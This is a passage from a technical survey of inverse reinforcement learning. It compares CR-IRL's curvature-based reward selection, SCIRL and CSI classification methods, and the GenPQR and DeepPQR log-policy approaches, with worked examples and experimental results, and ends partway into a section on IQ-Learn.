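The second criterion minimises the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues:

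$$\min_{w}\ \operatorname{tr} H(w) \qquad \text{subject to } \|w\|_2 \le 1,\ \ H(w) \preceq 0.$$

A zero eigenvalue no longer prevents a choice between rewards, because the other eigenvalues still affect the trace. The constraint is still necessary because a Hessian with eigenvalues −10 and 3 has a lower trace than one with −2 and −2, but describes a saddle point. Minimizing the trace under this constraint is again a semidefinite program, which takes longer to solve as the number of features grows.

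The third is the trace heuristic, which the main experiments used. It avoids semidefinite programming in three steps:

1. Discard every feature whose Hessian has both positive and negative eigenvalues.
2. Reverse the sign of every feature whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues.
3. Put the traces of the remaining features in a vector $\mathrm{tr}$ and minimise $w \cdot \mathrm{tr}$ over weight vectors of length 1.

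The last step has a closed form. A dot product with a fixed vector is smallest when the other vector points the opposite way, so

$$w = -\frac{\mathrm{tr}}{\|\mathrm{tr}\|_2}.$$

For traces of −3 and −4, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the combined trace is −5. After the second step no trace is positive, so no weight is negative. The combined Hessian then has no positive eigenvalue, because $\lambda_{\max}(A+B) \le \lambda_{\max}(A) + \lambda_{\max}(B)$. Without the minus sign in the formula, the weights would be −0.6 and −0.8, and the expert would be at a minimum.

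The heuristic can miss the best reward, as Metelli and colleagues acknowledge, because two discarded features may make a good one together. Suppose two features have diagonal Hessians, one with entries −3 and 1 and the other with entries 1 and −3. Each describes a saddle point, so the heuristic discards both features, leaving no reward to choose. Yet the Hessian of their sum has diagonal entries −2 and −2, which describes a maximum. If the learner had started from the normalised sum and difference of these features, the heuristic would have kept the sum. The result can therefore depend on which of several equivalent sets of features the heuristic receives.

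The largest eigenvalue and the trace also depend on the units of the policy parameters. Measuring one parameter in units ten times as large multiplies its curvature by 100, so that parameter may largely determine which reward is chosen. This resembles the scaling problem that Neu and Szepesvári found in Abbeel and Ng's method.

Metelli and colleagues compared the three criteria on a two-dimensional linear-quadratic problem with two policy parameters, using 20 demonstrations. In the first version, the two dimensions were independent. In the second, each dimension influenced the other, and the clone's policy family could not represent the expert exactly.

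| Criterion | Independent: largest eigenvalue | Independent: trace | Coupled: largest eigenvalue | Coupled: trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | −13,400 | −26,800 | −21,800 | −49,700 |
| Trace | −6,660 | −34,000 | −1,580 | −296,000 |
| Trace heuristic | −7,790 | −23,600 | −7,760 | −180,000 |

The heuristic reached 69% of the best trace in the independent problem and 61% in the coupled one. In the coupled problem, the trace criterion chose a reward that was 186 times as curved in one direction as in the other. A learner trained on the largest-eigenvalue reward in that problem approached the best parameters faster, and got closer to them, than one trained on the true reward. In the independent problem, all three recovered rewards trained a learner faster than the true reward, but the true reward brought the learner closer to the best parameters. These differences hardly affected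 the average return in either problem.

### Tests on three tasks

Metelli and colleagues then used the trace heuristic on three standard tasks. For each task, they trained a new learner on the recovered reward in the original environment and compared its progress with that of a learner trained on the true reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Noise in the expert's actions | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
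| Taxi | 100 | None, or 10% random | REINFORCE |
| Linear-quadratic control | 20 | Gaussian, with variance 0.01 or 1 | REINFORCE |
| Car on the Hill | 20 | 0%, 10% or 20% random | Fitted Q-iteration |

In the Taxi task, a driver collects a passenger at one of four places and delivers them to another. The true reward is 20 for a delivery, −1 for each step and −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. The learner started with random actions and gathered 100 new trajectories in each iteration. On average over 40 runs, it converged faster when trained on the recovered reward than on the true one, with or without noise in the expert's actions.

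The researchers also gave CR-IRL's features to two older methods, maximum-entropy IRL and linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), which returns a policy instead of a reward. Both need transition probabilities, which the researchers estimated from the 100 demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL learned slowly, and LPAL was sensitive to the expert's noise.

This comparison favours CR-IRL, because the older methods were designed for features that describe the task. Metelli and colleagues also ran all three selection methods on 100 proto-value functions, which are general-purpose features computed from how the states connect. On these, LPAL did best at both noise levels. The trace heuristic did poorly, so it seems to work well with CR-IRL's own features but not as a general way of choosing reward weights.

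Behavioural cloning did badly when the expert was noisy. A reviewer of the paper by Metelli and colleagues called this test unfair because CR-IRL used the correct model of the expert's noise and the cloned policy did not. The published version adds a clone with the matching noise model and still reports that cloning is very susceptible to noise.

However, the clone had only the 100 demonstrations, while the learner gathered 15,000 further trajectories in its first 150 iterations. The learner's advantage shows the value of combining a recovered reward with practice, and someone who has only logged data can't practice.

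In the linear-quadratic control task, the next state was the current state $s$ plus the correction $a$ plus a little noise, and the true reward was $-0.9s^2 - 0.9a^2$. The best policy makes an average correction of $ks$, with $k$ about −0.615, and the learner started from $k = -0.2$. When the expert's variance was 0.01, CR-IRL's reward brought the learner closer to the expert's $k$, and faster, than the true reward or the rewards GIRL recovered with squared or absolute-value features. When the variance was 1, the learner ended up well away from the best $k$. This did not lower its average return, because the exact value of $k$ matters less with so much randomness.

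With squared features, GIRL could express the true reward and recovered it almost exactly. Its reward was the closest to the true one in this test, but it did not train the fastest learner.

In Car on the Hill, a car must reach the top of a slope without rolling too far back or going too fast. The true reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 at every other step. The researchers trained the expert by fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a Q-function to a batch of recorded transitions. They used the same method to train learners on the recovered rewards. At every noise level, these learners converged faster than one trained on the true reward. With a noisy expert, they also did better than the clone. Some of the noisy expert's runs failed to reach the top, but the learner's runs all reached it in almost the fewest possible steps.

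These problems are small, with known true rewards and simulated experts. Metelli and colleagues say the method needs testing on more complex tasks and against deep-learning methods.

### Noisy curvature and hand-set penalties

Hessians are harder to estimate than gradients. For the one-step controller at $s = 1$, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in its corrections, the squared score in the Hessian formula averages 100 and the second derivative of the log-probability is −100. The two cancel on average, but the squared score varies widely from one correction to the next. The learner has to detect a small effect of the reward in the difference between these large numbers.

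In the linear-quadratic experiment with an expert variance of 1, the estimated curvature of the return under the true reward was −3.1, with an uncertainty of 7.3, so the estimate did not establish that the expert was at a maximum. Under CR-IRL's reward it was −1,854, with an uncertainty of 148. The sizes of the two estimates are not comparable because the scales of the rewards are not stated, but the second is much larger relative to its uncertainty. Part of this difference may arise because the selection gives larger weights to features whose errors happen to be negative, which tends to make the return under the chosen reward look more sharply curved on the same demonstrations than it really is.

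Policies with more parameters make the problem worse. The taxi policy has 240 parameters, so the learner must estimate a Hessian with 28,920 distinct entries for every feature from 100 trajectories. The cloned policy in Car on the Hill has 1,600 parameters, so the learner must estimate about 1.28 million entries per Hessian from 20 trajectories.

The car's clone probably also had more parameters than the log had state-action pairs, which can leave no compatible reward. But the clone was a weighted sum of 1,600 bell-shaped functions, each so wide that it fell by only 1% one unit from its centre. Neighbouring functions were nearly identical, so the policy had far fewer useful directions than parameters. The number of reward features must then have depended on the program's cut-off for singular values.

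A hand-set rule assigns the reward for state-action pairs that were not recorded. In the Taxi task, the rule gave them the lowest recorded reward. If the log contains only one action for a state, this rule is the learner's only information about the other actions there. A careful expert produces many such states, so much of what the learner was taught may come from the rule.

The rule also affects how the method responds to more data. With a noisy taxi driver, CR-IRL's results depended on the number of demonstrations. Metelli and colleagues explain that more demonstrations contain more of the expert's mistakes, which the recovered reward then does not penalise.

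In the linear-quadratic problem, the distance penalty helped most when the expert's variance was small, so that the log covered little of the space. The number of neighbours used for interpolation (1, 10 or 50) hardly mattered with the penalty but had a visible effect without it. CR-IRL was also less sensitive than GIRL to having few demonstrations, which Metelli and colleagues attribute to the penalty on unvisited regions. A control learner trained on the closeness term alone would show how much the gradient and the Hessian add.

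### Why a learner can do better on the recovered reward

Metelli and colleagues describe the faster learning as unexpected, and another reviewer asked them to explain it. The timing of the learner's feedback on mistakes probably explains much of the speedup.

Suppose a robot starts at the far end of a corridor, ten steps from its dock, and receives a reward of 1 for arriving, which ends the episode. If it steps forward or back at random, and stays in place if it steps back at the far end, it needs 110 steps on average to reach the dock. Until then, every action earns 0. If the optimal value function is used as a shaping potential, with a discount factor of 0.9, a step forward still earns 0, but a step back from five steps away immediately earns −0.125.

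Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, prove in general that the best actions then earn an expected reward of 0 and all others earn less. A learner can therefore judge an action without considering later rewards. CR-IRL's features have the form of advantages, so a reward built from them can give the same kind of immediate signal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as initializing the Q-values with the potential, so a good potential gives the learner a head start.

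Shaping does not always help. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a shaping term that leaves the optimal policies unchanged is safe but does not necessarily speed up learning. It cites an analysis by Laud and DeJong, who attribute shaping's benefit to a shorter "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that a learner designed to use a good shaping term can ignore parts of the state space, such as half of a maze. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) found that a measure of how hard an environment is to learn accurately predicted how shaping changed the number of samples two common algorithms needed.

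Earlier feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because CR-IRL's reward also beat the expert's advantage function in the linear-quadratic test. Choosing a sharply curved return probably helped too. When the learner's parameter $k$ is near the expert's parameter $k_E$, the gradient is about $h\,(k_E - k)$, where $h$ is the size of the curvature, so a sharper peak gives a larger gradient towards the expert. Multiplying the reward by a constant would not have the same effect, because it would scale the gradient and its noise equally. The penalty outside the log may also have contributed.

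None of this requires the recovered reward to be the true one. Zou and colleagues' ideal reward marks every wrong action immediately, but calculating it exactly requires the solution to the task. CR-IRL starts from demonstrations of a solution and can pass information about it to the learner through the reward, whereas a learner trained on the true reward has to find the solution itself. Even the trivial reward that only restates the expert's policy would give immediate feedback.

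In the car experiment with a noiseless expert, the learner matched the expert after a single iteration. Fitted Q-iteration normally starts with all Q-values at zero, so its first iteration only fits the immediate reward. Choosing the action with the highest immediate reward was apparently enough to drive the car up the hill, so the recovered reward already worked much like a policy. It also looked very different from the true reward, because it was non-zero only where the true reward was 0, except in the state the car reaches by arriving at the top slowly enough.

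*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) instead measures how close the expert's return comes to the best possible return under a candidate reward. "Compatibility" in this sense is a matter of degree and does not mean a zero gradient. In the three-action example, under CR-IRL's reward (−4, 4, −1), the expert averages 0 and the best policy earns 4, a shortfall of half the reward's range. Under the more natural reward (−1, 0, 1), the expert averages 3/7 and the best policy earns 1, a shortfall of 29% of the range. CR-IRL's reward fits worse by this measure because the comparison includes policies outside the expert's family.

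Metelli and colleagues did not train a learner in a changed environment, which would have been a better test of whether CR-IRL had recovered the expert's aims. They expect little transfer in general, because a reward that penalises departures from the expert's policy leads the learner back to that policy. They suggest that a very exploratory expert might give a more transferable reward, because its log would contain almost every state and action, leaving few state-action pairs to penalise by hand.

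## Can reward recovery be reduced to classification and regression?

CR-IRL clones the expert and then uses gradients and Hessians to recover a reward. A more direct method is possible when the actions are discrete. Cloning is then a classification problem, and many classifiers score each label and pick the one with the highest score. An optimal agent likewise picks the action with the highest Q-value. If a learner treats the classifier's scores as Q-values, it can calculate a reward from them with ordinary supervised learning.

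### Classifying with feature totals

Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, used this parallel in 2012 to build a method called SCIRL. They take the reward to be a weighted sum of state features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, so the expert's Q-function has the same weights:

$$Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) = w \cdot \mu_E(s,a), \qquad \mu_E(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

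The learner estimates the feature totals $\mu_E(s,a)$ and uses them as the classifier's inputs. It then trains the classifier to score the expert's action above the others, and takes the resulting weights as the reward weights.

For the docking robot, the features mark whether it is away or docked. From away, switching at once gives feature totals of (1, 9), and staying one step too long gives (1.9, 8.1). From the dock, the totals are (0, 10) for staying and (0.9, 9.1) for switching. In both places, the wrong command adds 0.9 to the away total and subtracts 0.9 from the docked total. A classifier that finds the smallest weights scoring the expert's action at least 1 higher than the alternative returns about −0.56 for being away and 0.56 for being docked.

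The expert's policy stays the same throughout, so the learner has to estimate the feature totals only once. It never has to find the best policy for a candidate reward. Klein and colleagues also bound how far the expert can be from optimal under the recovered reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\big[V^*(s) - V^{\pi_E}(s)\big] \le \frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar\varepsilon_Q + \varepsilon_c\,\frac{2\gamma\,\|r\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

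Here $\rho_E$ is the distribution of states the expert visits, and $\varepsilon_c$ is the share of those states in which the classifier picks a different action. $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ is the error in the Q-values caused by misestimating the feature totals, and $C_f$ grows with how much the states visited by other policies can differ from the expert's. The bound is loose. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of at most 1, exact feature totals and $C_f = 1$, it allows a shortfall of 1.8 from a best possible return of 10 when the classifier errs in only 1% of the expert's states.

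A reward of zero satisfies any bound of this kind. But training moves the weights away from zero, because a classifier with zero weights would do no better than chance, which with five actions means being wrong 80% of the time.

The theory assumes that the expert is deterministic, and $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ covers every action, including those the expert never takes. Klein and colleagues recommend collecting some transitions in which the expert's actions are mixed with others. For logs without any, they offer a heuristic, which is to assume that a wrong action just delays the right one by a step. The feature totals of every rejected action are then $\gamma$ times those of the expert's action $a_E$, and the margin condition becomes

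$$(1-\gamma)\; w \cdot \mu_E(s, a_E) \ge 1.$$

The rejected actions no longer appear in the condition, which now requires only that the expert's own value be high in every recorded state. A constant reward of 1 satisfies it. The method avoids returning a constant because the classifier penalises large weights, which favours the features that the expert collects most. For the robot, the smallest weights that satisfy the condition are 0.12 for being away and 1.10 for being docked, in proportion to the one step it spends away and the nine it spends docked.

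This was enough in a test on a simulated three-lane highway. The features marked 729 combinations of the car's position, its speed and the position of the nearest other car. The expert's true reward was higher for speed and lower for collisions and driving off the road. With the heuristic, the recovered reward can be positive only for combinations that appear in the log or lie on the path of a recorded drive, so it leads a new driver towards the situations the expert was in. After about 100 recorded transitions, the best policy for this reward matched Abbeel and Ng's projection method, which had an exact model of the road, and both came close to the expert. A plain classifier with 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL with about ten. One run of SCIRL was roughly a hundred times faster than 70 passes of the projection method.

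### Solving the Bellman equation for the reward

SCIRL still needs a feature list. A year later, Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, split the work into two supervised steps, and called the result CSI. A classifier learns a score function $q(s,a)$ of any form, and a regression then produces the reward. The equation that connects them is the Bellman equation solved for the reward, which Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, write out as

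$$r(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} q(s',a').$$

The learner doesn't need to know $P$. For each recorded transition, it computes $q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')$ from the next state in the log. The regression then averages these values over the next states that can follow the same action. (*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* uses a similar subtraction in a method based on diffusion policies.)

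Any score function is the optimal Q-function of the reward that this equation gives, so the expert is optimal for that reward whenever the classifier makes no mistakes. But many classifiers make no mistakes, and their rewards can differ. Suppose a classifier scores the docking robot's right command 1 and its wrong command 0. The equation then gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for each right command and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for each wrong one, which is the trivial reward with a constant added. A classifier that scores the right command 5 when away and 1 when docked is just as accurate, but its rewards are 4.1 for switching when away, 0.1 for staying when docked and −4.5 for either mistake.

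A deterministic expert shows only which action it ranks first, so the classifier's training objective determines the size of the gaps. Pirotta and Restelli make the related point that CSI seeks a reward for which the expert is nearly optimal, not the expert's own reward. They add that both SCIRL and CSI assume an optimal, deterministic expert and need either extra exploratory data or a heuristic. Klein's doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse* (2013), presents a generic version of CSI and one with a heuristic for logs that contain only the expert's actions.

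To favour some scores over others, Piot and colleagues train a classifier while penalising the absolute size of the reward that its scores imply, because they expect true rewards to be zero most of the time. Their method, RCAL, builds the scores from a sum of small decision trees, so it doesn't need a hand-written feature list. RCAL returns a policy, though, and uses the reward only to improve the classifier. For methods that do return a reward, Piot and colleagues report that the policy was often poor when they had to train it on that reward using only the expert's transitions.

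### An expert who takes better actions more often

An expert whose actions vary provides more information, as long as the variation follows some rule. The most common assumption is that the expert is soft-optimal, which means that it maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

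$H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\alpha)}.$$

The Q-function in this formula satisfies the soft Bellman equation, in which a smooth function of the Q-values replaces the maximum:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha).$$

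As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $V$ approaches the largest Q-value and the expert becomes deterministic. As it grows, the expert's choices approach pure chance.

Economists derive the same probabilities from dynamic discrete choice models. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) describes the connection. In these models, the agent sees a random shock to each action's reward, which the researcher does not see, and always takes the best action given the shocks. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the action probabilities are the ones above. Under this interpretation, the expert makes no mistakes, and its behaviour looks random only because the researcher can't see the shocks.

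With $\alpha = 1$, the difference between two Q-values is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log \frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi_E(b \mid s)}.$$

If the expert takes one action twice as often as another, the first is better by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The data now determine the gaps between actions, which in CSI depended on the classifier's training objective.

### Why the log-policy is already a reward

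The last formula leaves one unknown in each state. Taking logarithms of the policy gives $Q(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + V(s)$, and putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Every bounded function $V$ produces a reward that explains the behaviour equally well. The simplest choice is $V = 0$, which gives $r = \log \pi_E$. If the value of every state is zero, the Q-function equals the reward, so the value computed from it is $\log \sum_a \exp(\log \pi_E(a \mid s)) = \log 1 = 0$, as assumed.

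van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, use this as their starting point. A learner that clones the expert and takes logarithms has already found a reward under which the expert is soft-optimal. It needs no transitions, no regression and no discount factor. In a sense this is the trivial reward again, but graded, so that rare actions cost more than common ones.

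The other solutions differ from it by potential-based shaping, with $V$ as the potential up to sign. To single one out, van der Laan and colleagues add a normalisation. The researcher chooses a reference policy $\nu(a \mid s)$ and a function $g(s)$, and requires that

$$\sum_a \nu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s) \quad \text{in every state}.$$

This adds one equation per state, which is enough to determine $V$. If $\nu$ gives every action the same probability and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state average to zero across actions. If $\nu$ always takes one particular action, the condition fixes that action's reward.

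The normalisation is an assumption about the reward that we cannot confirm from the log. Suppose the docking robot is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1 and gives the right command 90% of the time in both places. The table shows its log-policy and three normalised rewards.

| State | Command | Log-policy | Commands average 0 | *Stay* earns 0 | Average is 0 away and 2.44 docked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
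| Away | Switch | −0.11 | 1.10 | 21.97 | 0 |
| Away | Stay | −2.30 | −1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Docked | Stay | −0.11 | 1.10 | 0 | 2.44 |
| Docked | Switch | −2.30 | −1.10 | −21.97 | 2.44 |

Depending on the reward, the robot appears to like giving right commands, to earn a large sum for arriving at the dock and lose it on leaving, or to like being docked. All four rewards predict the same behaviour, and they also give the same differences in return between other policies in the same environment. Under all four, a robot that starts from away, docks and stays there collects 21.97 more than one that never moves. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference between any two policies' returns does not depend on the normalisation. Someone who only wants to rank policies in the original environment can therefore use the log-policy unchanged.

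The choice matters if the environment changes. If the robot's two commands are swapped, as before, only the reward in the last column makes a robot that is away go to the dock. Under the other rewards, the robot does better by issuing *switch* forever. The choice matters just as much to a researcher who wants to interpret the reward, because the columns imply different goals for the robot.

The temperature and the discount factor also have to come from outside the log. Behaviour determines the reward only relative to the temperature, so an expert with stronger preferences and more noise can look the same as one with weaker preferences and less noise. When $g$ is zero, a wrong temperature multiplies the reward by a constant without changing the order of the actions. Geng and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge to correct the scale, such as the average reward earned in the recorded period.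 In their tests, when the true temperature was 0.1, assuming it was 1 increased the error significantly.

### From log-policy to reward in three steps

van der Laan and colleagues call their algorithm GenPQR, for generalised policy-to-Q-to-reward. Its inputs are recorded transitions $(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$, a normalisation and a discount factor.

1. Fit a classifier that predicts the expert's action probabilities, and take the logarithm, $\hat u(s,a) \approx \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$.
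2. Estimate the Q-function of the reference policy, using $\hat u - g$ as the reward:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \approx \hat u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'} \nu(a' \mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')\Big].$$

3. Subtract the average over the reference policy and add $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \nu(a' \mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a') + g(s).$$

The procedure works because the unknown value $V(s)$ is minus the reference policy's value in this artificial problem. For the robot with rewards averaging zero, the log-policy averages −1.204 over the two commands. A reference policy that picks commands at random therefore has a value of −12.04 in both places. The Q-value of a right command is −0.105 − 0.9 × 12.04 = −10.94, and subtracting −12.04 gives 1.10, as in the table.

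A learner can carry out the middle step by fitted Q-evaluation, a series of regressions that starts with $\hat Q = 0$. In each round, the learner computes the right-hand side of the equation for every recorded transition, using the current $\hat Q$ at the recorded next state, and fits a new $\hat Q$ to the results. The reference policy stays fixed, so the learner only evaluates it and does not search for a better one. Standard regression methods such as decision trees and neural networks can do the fitting. The first step also allows different methods, so a learner can take the policy from another IRL method and use GenPQR to convert that method's reward to a different normalisation.

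### The cost of relying on one action

GenPQR generalises DeepPQR, a method by Geng and colleagues that uses an anchor action whose reward the researcher knows in advance. The anchor is usually the choice to do nothing. For example, a firm that stays out of a market earns nothing from it.

DeepPQR also begins with the policy, but it then estimates the Q-function of the anchor action $a^\dagger$ alone. With a temperature of 1, the soft value of the next state is $Q(s',a^\dagger) - \log \pi_E(a^\dagger \mid s')$, so

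$$Q(s,a^\dagger) = g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a^\dagger) - \log \pi_E(a^\dagger \mid s') \,\big|\, s, a^\dagger\big].$$

This decision problem is easy to solve because only one action is available. The learner then uses log-probability ratios to calculate the Q-values of the other actions, and another regression to estimate the value of the next state so that it can be subtracted. Geng and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reward exactly when given the true transition probabilities, the true policy and the correct reward for the anchor.

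DeepPQR's weakness is that the expectation is conditional on the anchor action, so it can be estimated only from transitions in which the expert took that action. If the anchor is doing nothing, and the expert does nothing in 5% of its steps, DeepPQR learns the anchor's Q-function from 5% of the logged transitions. GenPQR can impose the same anchor condition, but its regressions use every transition, and it computes the reward directly from $\hat Q$ without a final regression.

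Neither method can detect a false anchor. Geng and colleagues tested a reward that depended only on the state, so no action had zero reward in every state, and gave DeepPQR a randomly chosen action as its anchor. AIRL, which assumes a state-only reward, did best.

### How errors reach the reward

The error bound for GenPQR has one part for the Q-function and another for the log-policy, so a researcher can combine existing guarantees for their chosen classifier and regression method. Both parts grow if the expert rarely takes the actions that the reference policy favours. An anchor action that the expert takes with probability 0.001 can multiply the error by about 32, the square root of 1,000. Using the expert's own policy as the reference removes this factor, but the researcher must then know the expert's average reward in each state.

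Errors in the log-policy also build up over future steps. With a discount of 0.9, the bound multiplies them by at least 10.

The bound applies only if the expert gives some probability to each action the reference policy takes and visits the states where that policy would end up in the long run. Those long-run states must also include the ones that the expert's recorded actions lead to. A careful driver's log might not meet these conditions under an average-zero normalisation, because a driver choosing actions at random would soon reach places the careful driver never goes. The bound also limits only the average error over the expert's own states and actions, so errors on rare ones can be large.

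An almost deterministic expert causes a further problem, since a small error in a small probability can greatly change its logarithm. Estimating 0.004 when the true probability is 0.001 is a negligible error for a cloned policy, but it changes the log-policy by 1.39. That is twice the difference in log-policy between two actions when the expert takes one twice as often as the other. SCIRL and CSI assume a deterministic expert, which is the worst case for GenPQR. In their experiments, van der Laan and colleagues kept all estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

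### Tests with a known reward

Those experiments adapt a synthetic problem from Geng and colleagues, with five continuous state variables, a discount of 0.9 and trajectories of ten steps. The simulated expert is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1, and one action has a reward of zero, so the assumptions of both methods hold. The researchers repeated each test with 100 random seeds and compared the recovered rewards with the true ones.

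The first test had five actions, and both methods used the same policy estimate and the same type of neural network. The errors are mean squared errors.

| Trajectories | Transitions with the anchor action | DeepPQR error | GenPQR error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage is large when anchor data are scarce and small when they are plentiful. It also took about 30% less time in each case.

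The shared policy estimate in this comparison came from AIRL, which samples the environment, so the comparison is not a clean test of batch learning. A learner with only logged data would have to use a policy estimated by behavior cloning. In a second test, with 1,000 trajectories, van der Laan and colleagues tried both the AIRL estimate and the cloned policy.

| Method | Source of the policy | Error | Correlation with the true reward |
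|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, neural network | Cloning | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, neural network | AIRL | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR | AIRL | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GenPQR, boosted trees | Cloning | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| GenPQR, boosted trees | AIRL | 1.07 | 0.41 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Its own | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | AIRL | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| Log-policy | AIRL | 3.40 | 0.37 |

Cloning gave the more accurate reward, and with neural networks it cut the running time by more than four fifths. The clone also predicted the expert's actions better on new data, so at least here, giving up access to the environment did not make the results worse. Given the estimated policy, the log-policy fits the behaviour as well as any reward can, yet it has the largest error in the table, which shows how heavily the accuracy of the recovered reward depends on the normalisation.

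The choice of regression method mattered even more than the choice of policy estimate. Part of the gap between neural networks and trees may come from the number of rounds, since the networks had eight and the trees four. With a discount of 0.9, 66% of the initial error in the Q-function can remain after four rounds and 43% after eight. However, any error shared by all actions in a state cancels in the final subtraction.

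The researchers then kept the log at 2,500 trajectories and raised the number of actions from 5 to 40. The number of anchor transitions fell from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4 with 40 actions, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 with either policy estimate.

In the last experiment, a more general normalisation let the learner combine two separate samples from a problem with 20 actions. One recorded only states and actions, and the other only states and noisy measurements of the immediate reward. A hospital might be in this position if one database lists treatments and another lists how patients felt afterwards. Neither sample alone determines the reward, but because the same policy generated both, the second gives the expert's average reward in each state. That average can serve as $g$, with the expert's own policy as the reference.

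With 100 trajectories in the second sample, this had an error of 0.45, about the same as GenPQR with the anchor (0.44). With 5,000, the error fell to 0.21, compared with 2.25 for DeepPQR. Even with the true policy and the true averages, GenPQR had an error of 0.10, which must come from the regressions in the middle step. The improvement depends on measured rewards, though, which a log of pure demonstrations does not contain.

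### Two readings of the same three actions

The expert with three actions, who takes them with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, gives the soft model an easy problem. There is only one decision, so the Q-function is the reward. The logarithms of the probabilities are −1.95, −1.25 and −0.56, and subtracting their average gives

$$r = (-0.69,\ 0,\ 0.69).$$

The third action is the best, the first is the worst, and each action is twice as probable as the one ranked just below it. For the same expert, CR-IRL's gradient condition gave (−4, 4, −1), in which the second action has the highest value.

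Each answer is correct under its own model of the expert. CR-IRL assumes that the expert maximises expected reward alone, but can only choose among policies proportional to $e^{\theta x}$, where $x$ is −1, 0 or 1. Such an expert could have taken the third action more often by raising $\theta$. Since it did not, the third action cannot be as attractive as its frequency suggests. A soft-optimal expert can choose any probabilities, and takes the third action only 57% of the time because it values variety as well as reward.

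The soft reading gives a scaled copy of (−1, 0, 1), which CR-IRL's gradient condition rules out. Raising $\theta$ increases the expected reward and reduces the entropy at the same rate, 0.37, so the expert is at a maximum of their sum, not of the expected reward alone. A soft-optimal expert with CR-IRL's reward (−4, 4, −1) and a temperature of 1 would take the middle action 99% of the time.

The soft model also avoids a problem with CR-IRL, which has no reward features left when policies are fully flexible. With an entropy bonus, an expert can prefer one action and still sometimes choose others. However, the model assumes that all of this variation follows a single rule with a single temperature. If a doctor varies a treatment for reasons missing from the records, and those reasons do not behave like Gumbel shocks, taking logarithms of the action frequencies will still produce preferences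 that look precise.

Both models fit the three probabilities exactly, so more data of the same kind cannot show which is right. Observing the expert with every reward doubled could. An expert restricted to CR-IRL's family would not change its behaviour, because the same $\theta$ would still be best, whereas a soft-optimal expert with a fixed temperature would take the third action 76% of the time instead of 57%.

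## How is the reward loop avoided with neural networks and continuous actions?

Recovering a reward by classification and regression is easiest when the expert picks from a short list of actions. When actions are continuous, as with a robot arm, the policy is a probability density and the soft value of a state is an integral over all possible actions. Most neural-network methods for these problems alternate between updating the reward and the policy.

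A learner can train from stored data instead of running a policy in the environment. It can also avoid alternating between learning a reward and improving a policy, and either change is possible without the other. The method of Jain and colleagues has no separate search for a reward, but it runs its policy in the environment throughout training. Offline maximum-likelihood IRL (offline ML-IRL) uses only stored data, but it has to improve its policy again whenever the reward changes, which can be slow even without new samples.

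### What earlier methods remove and keep

*IQ-Learn* (2021) replaces the search over rewards with a search over Q-functions. For a fixed policy $\pi$, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')],$$

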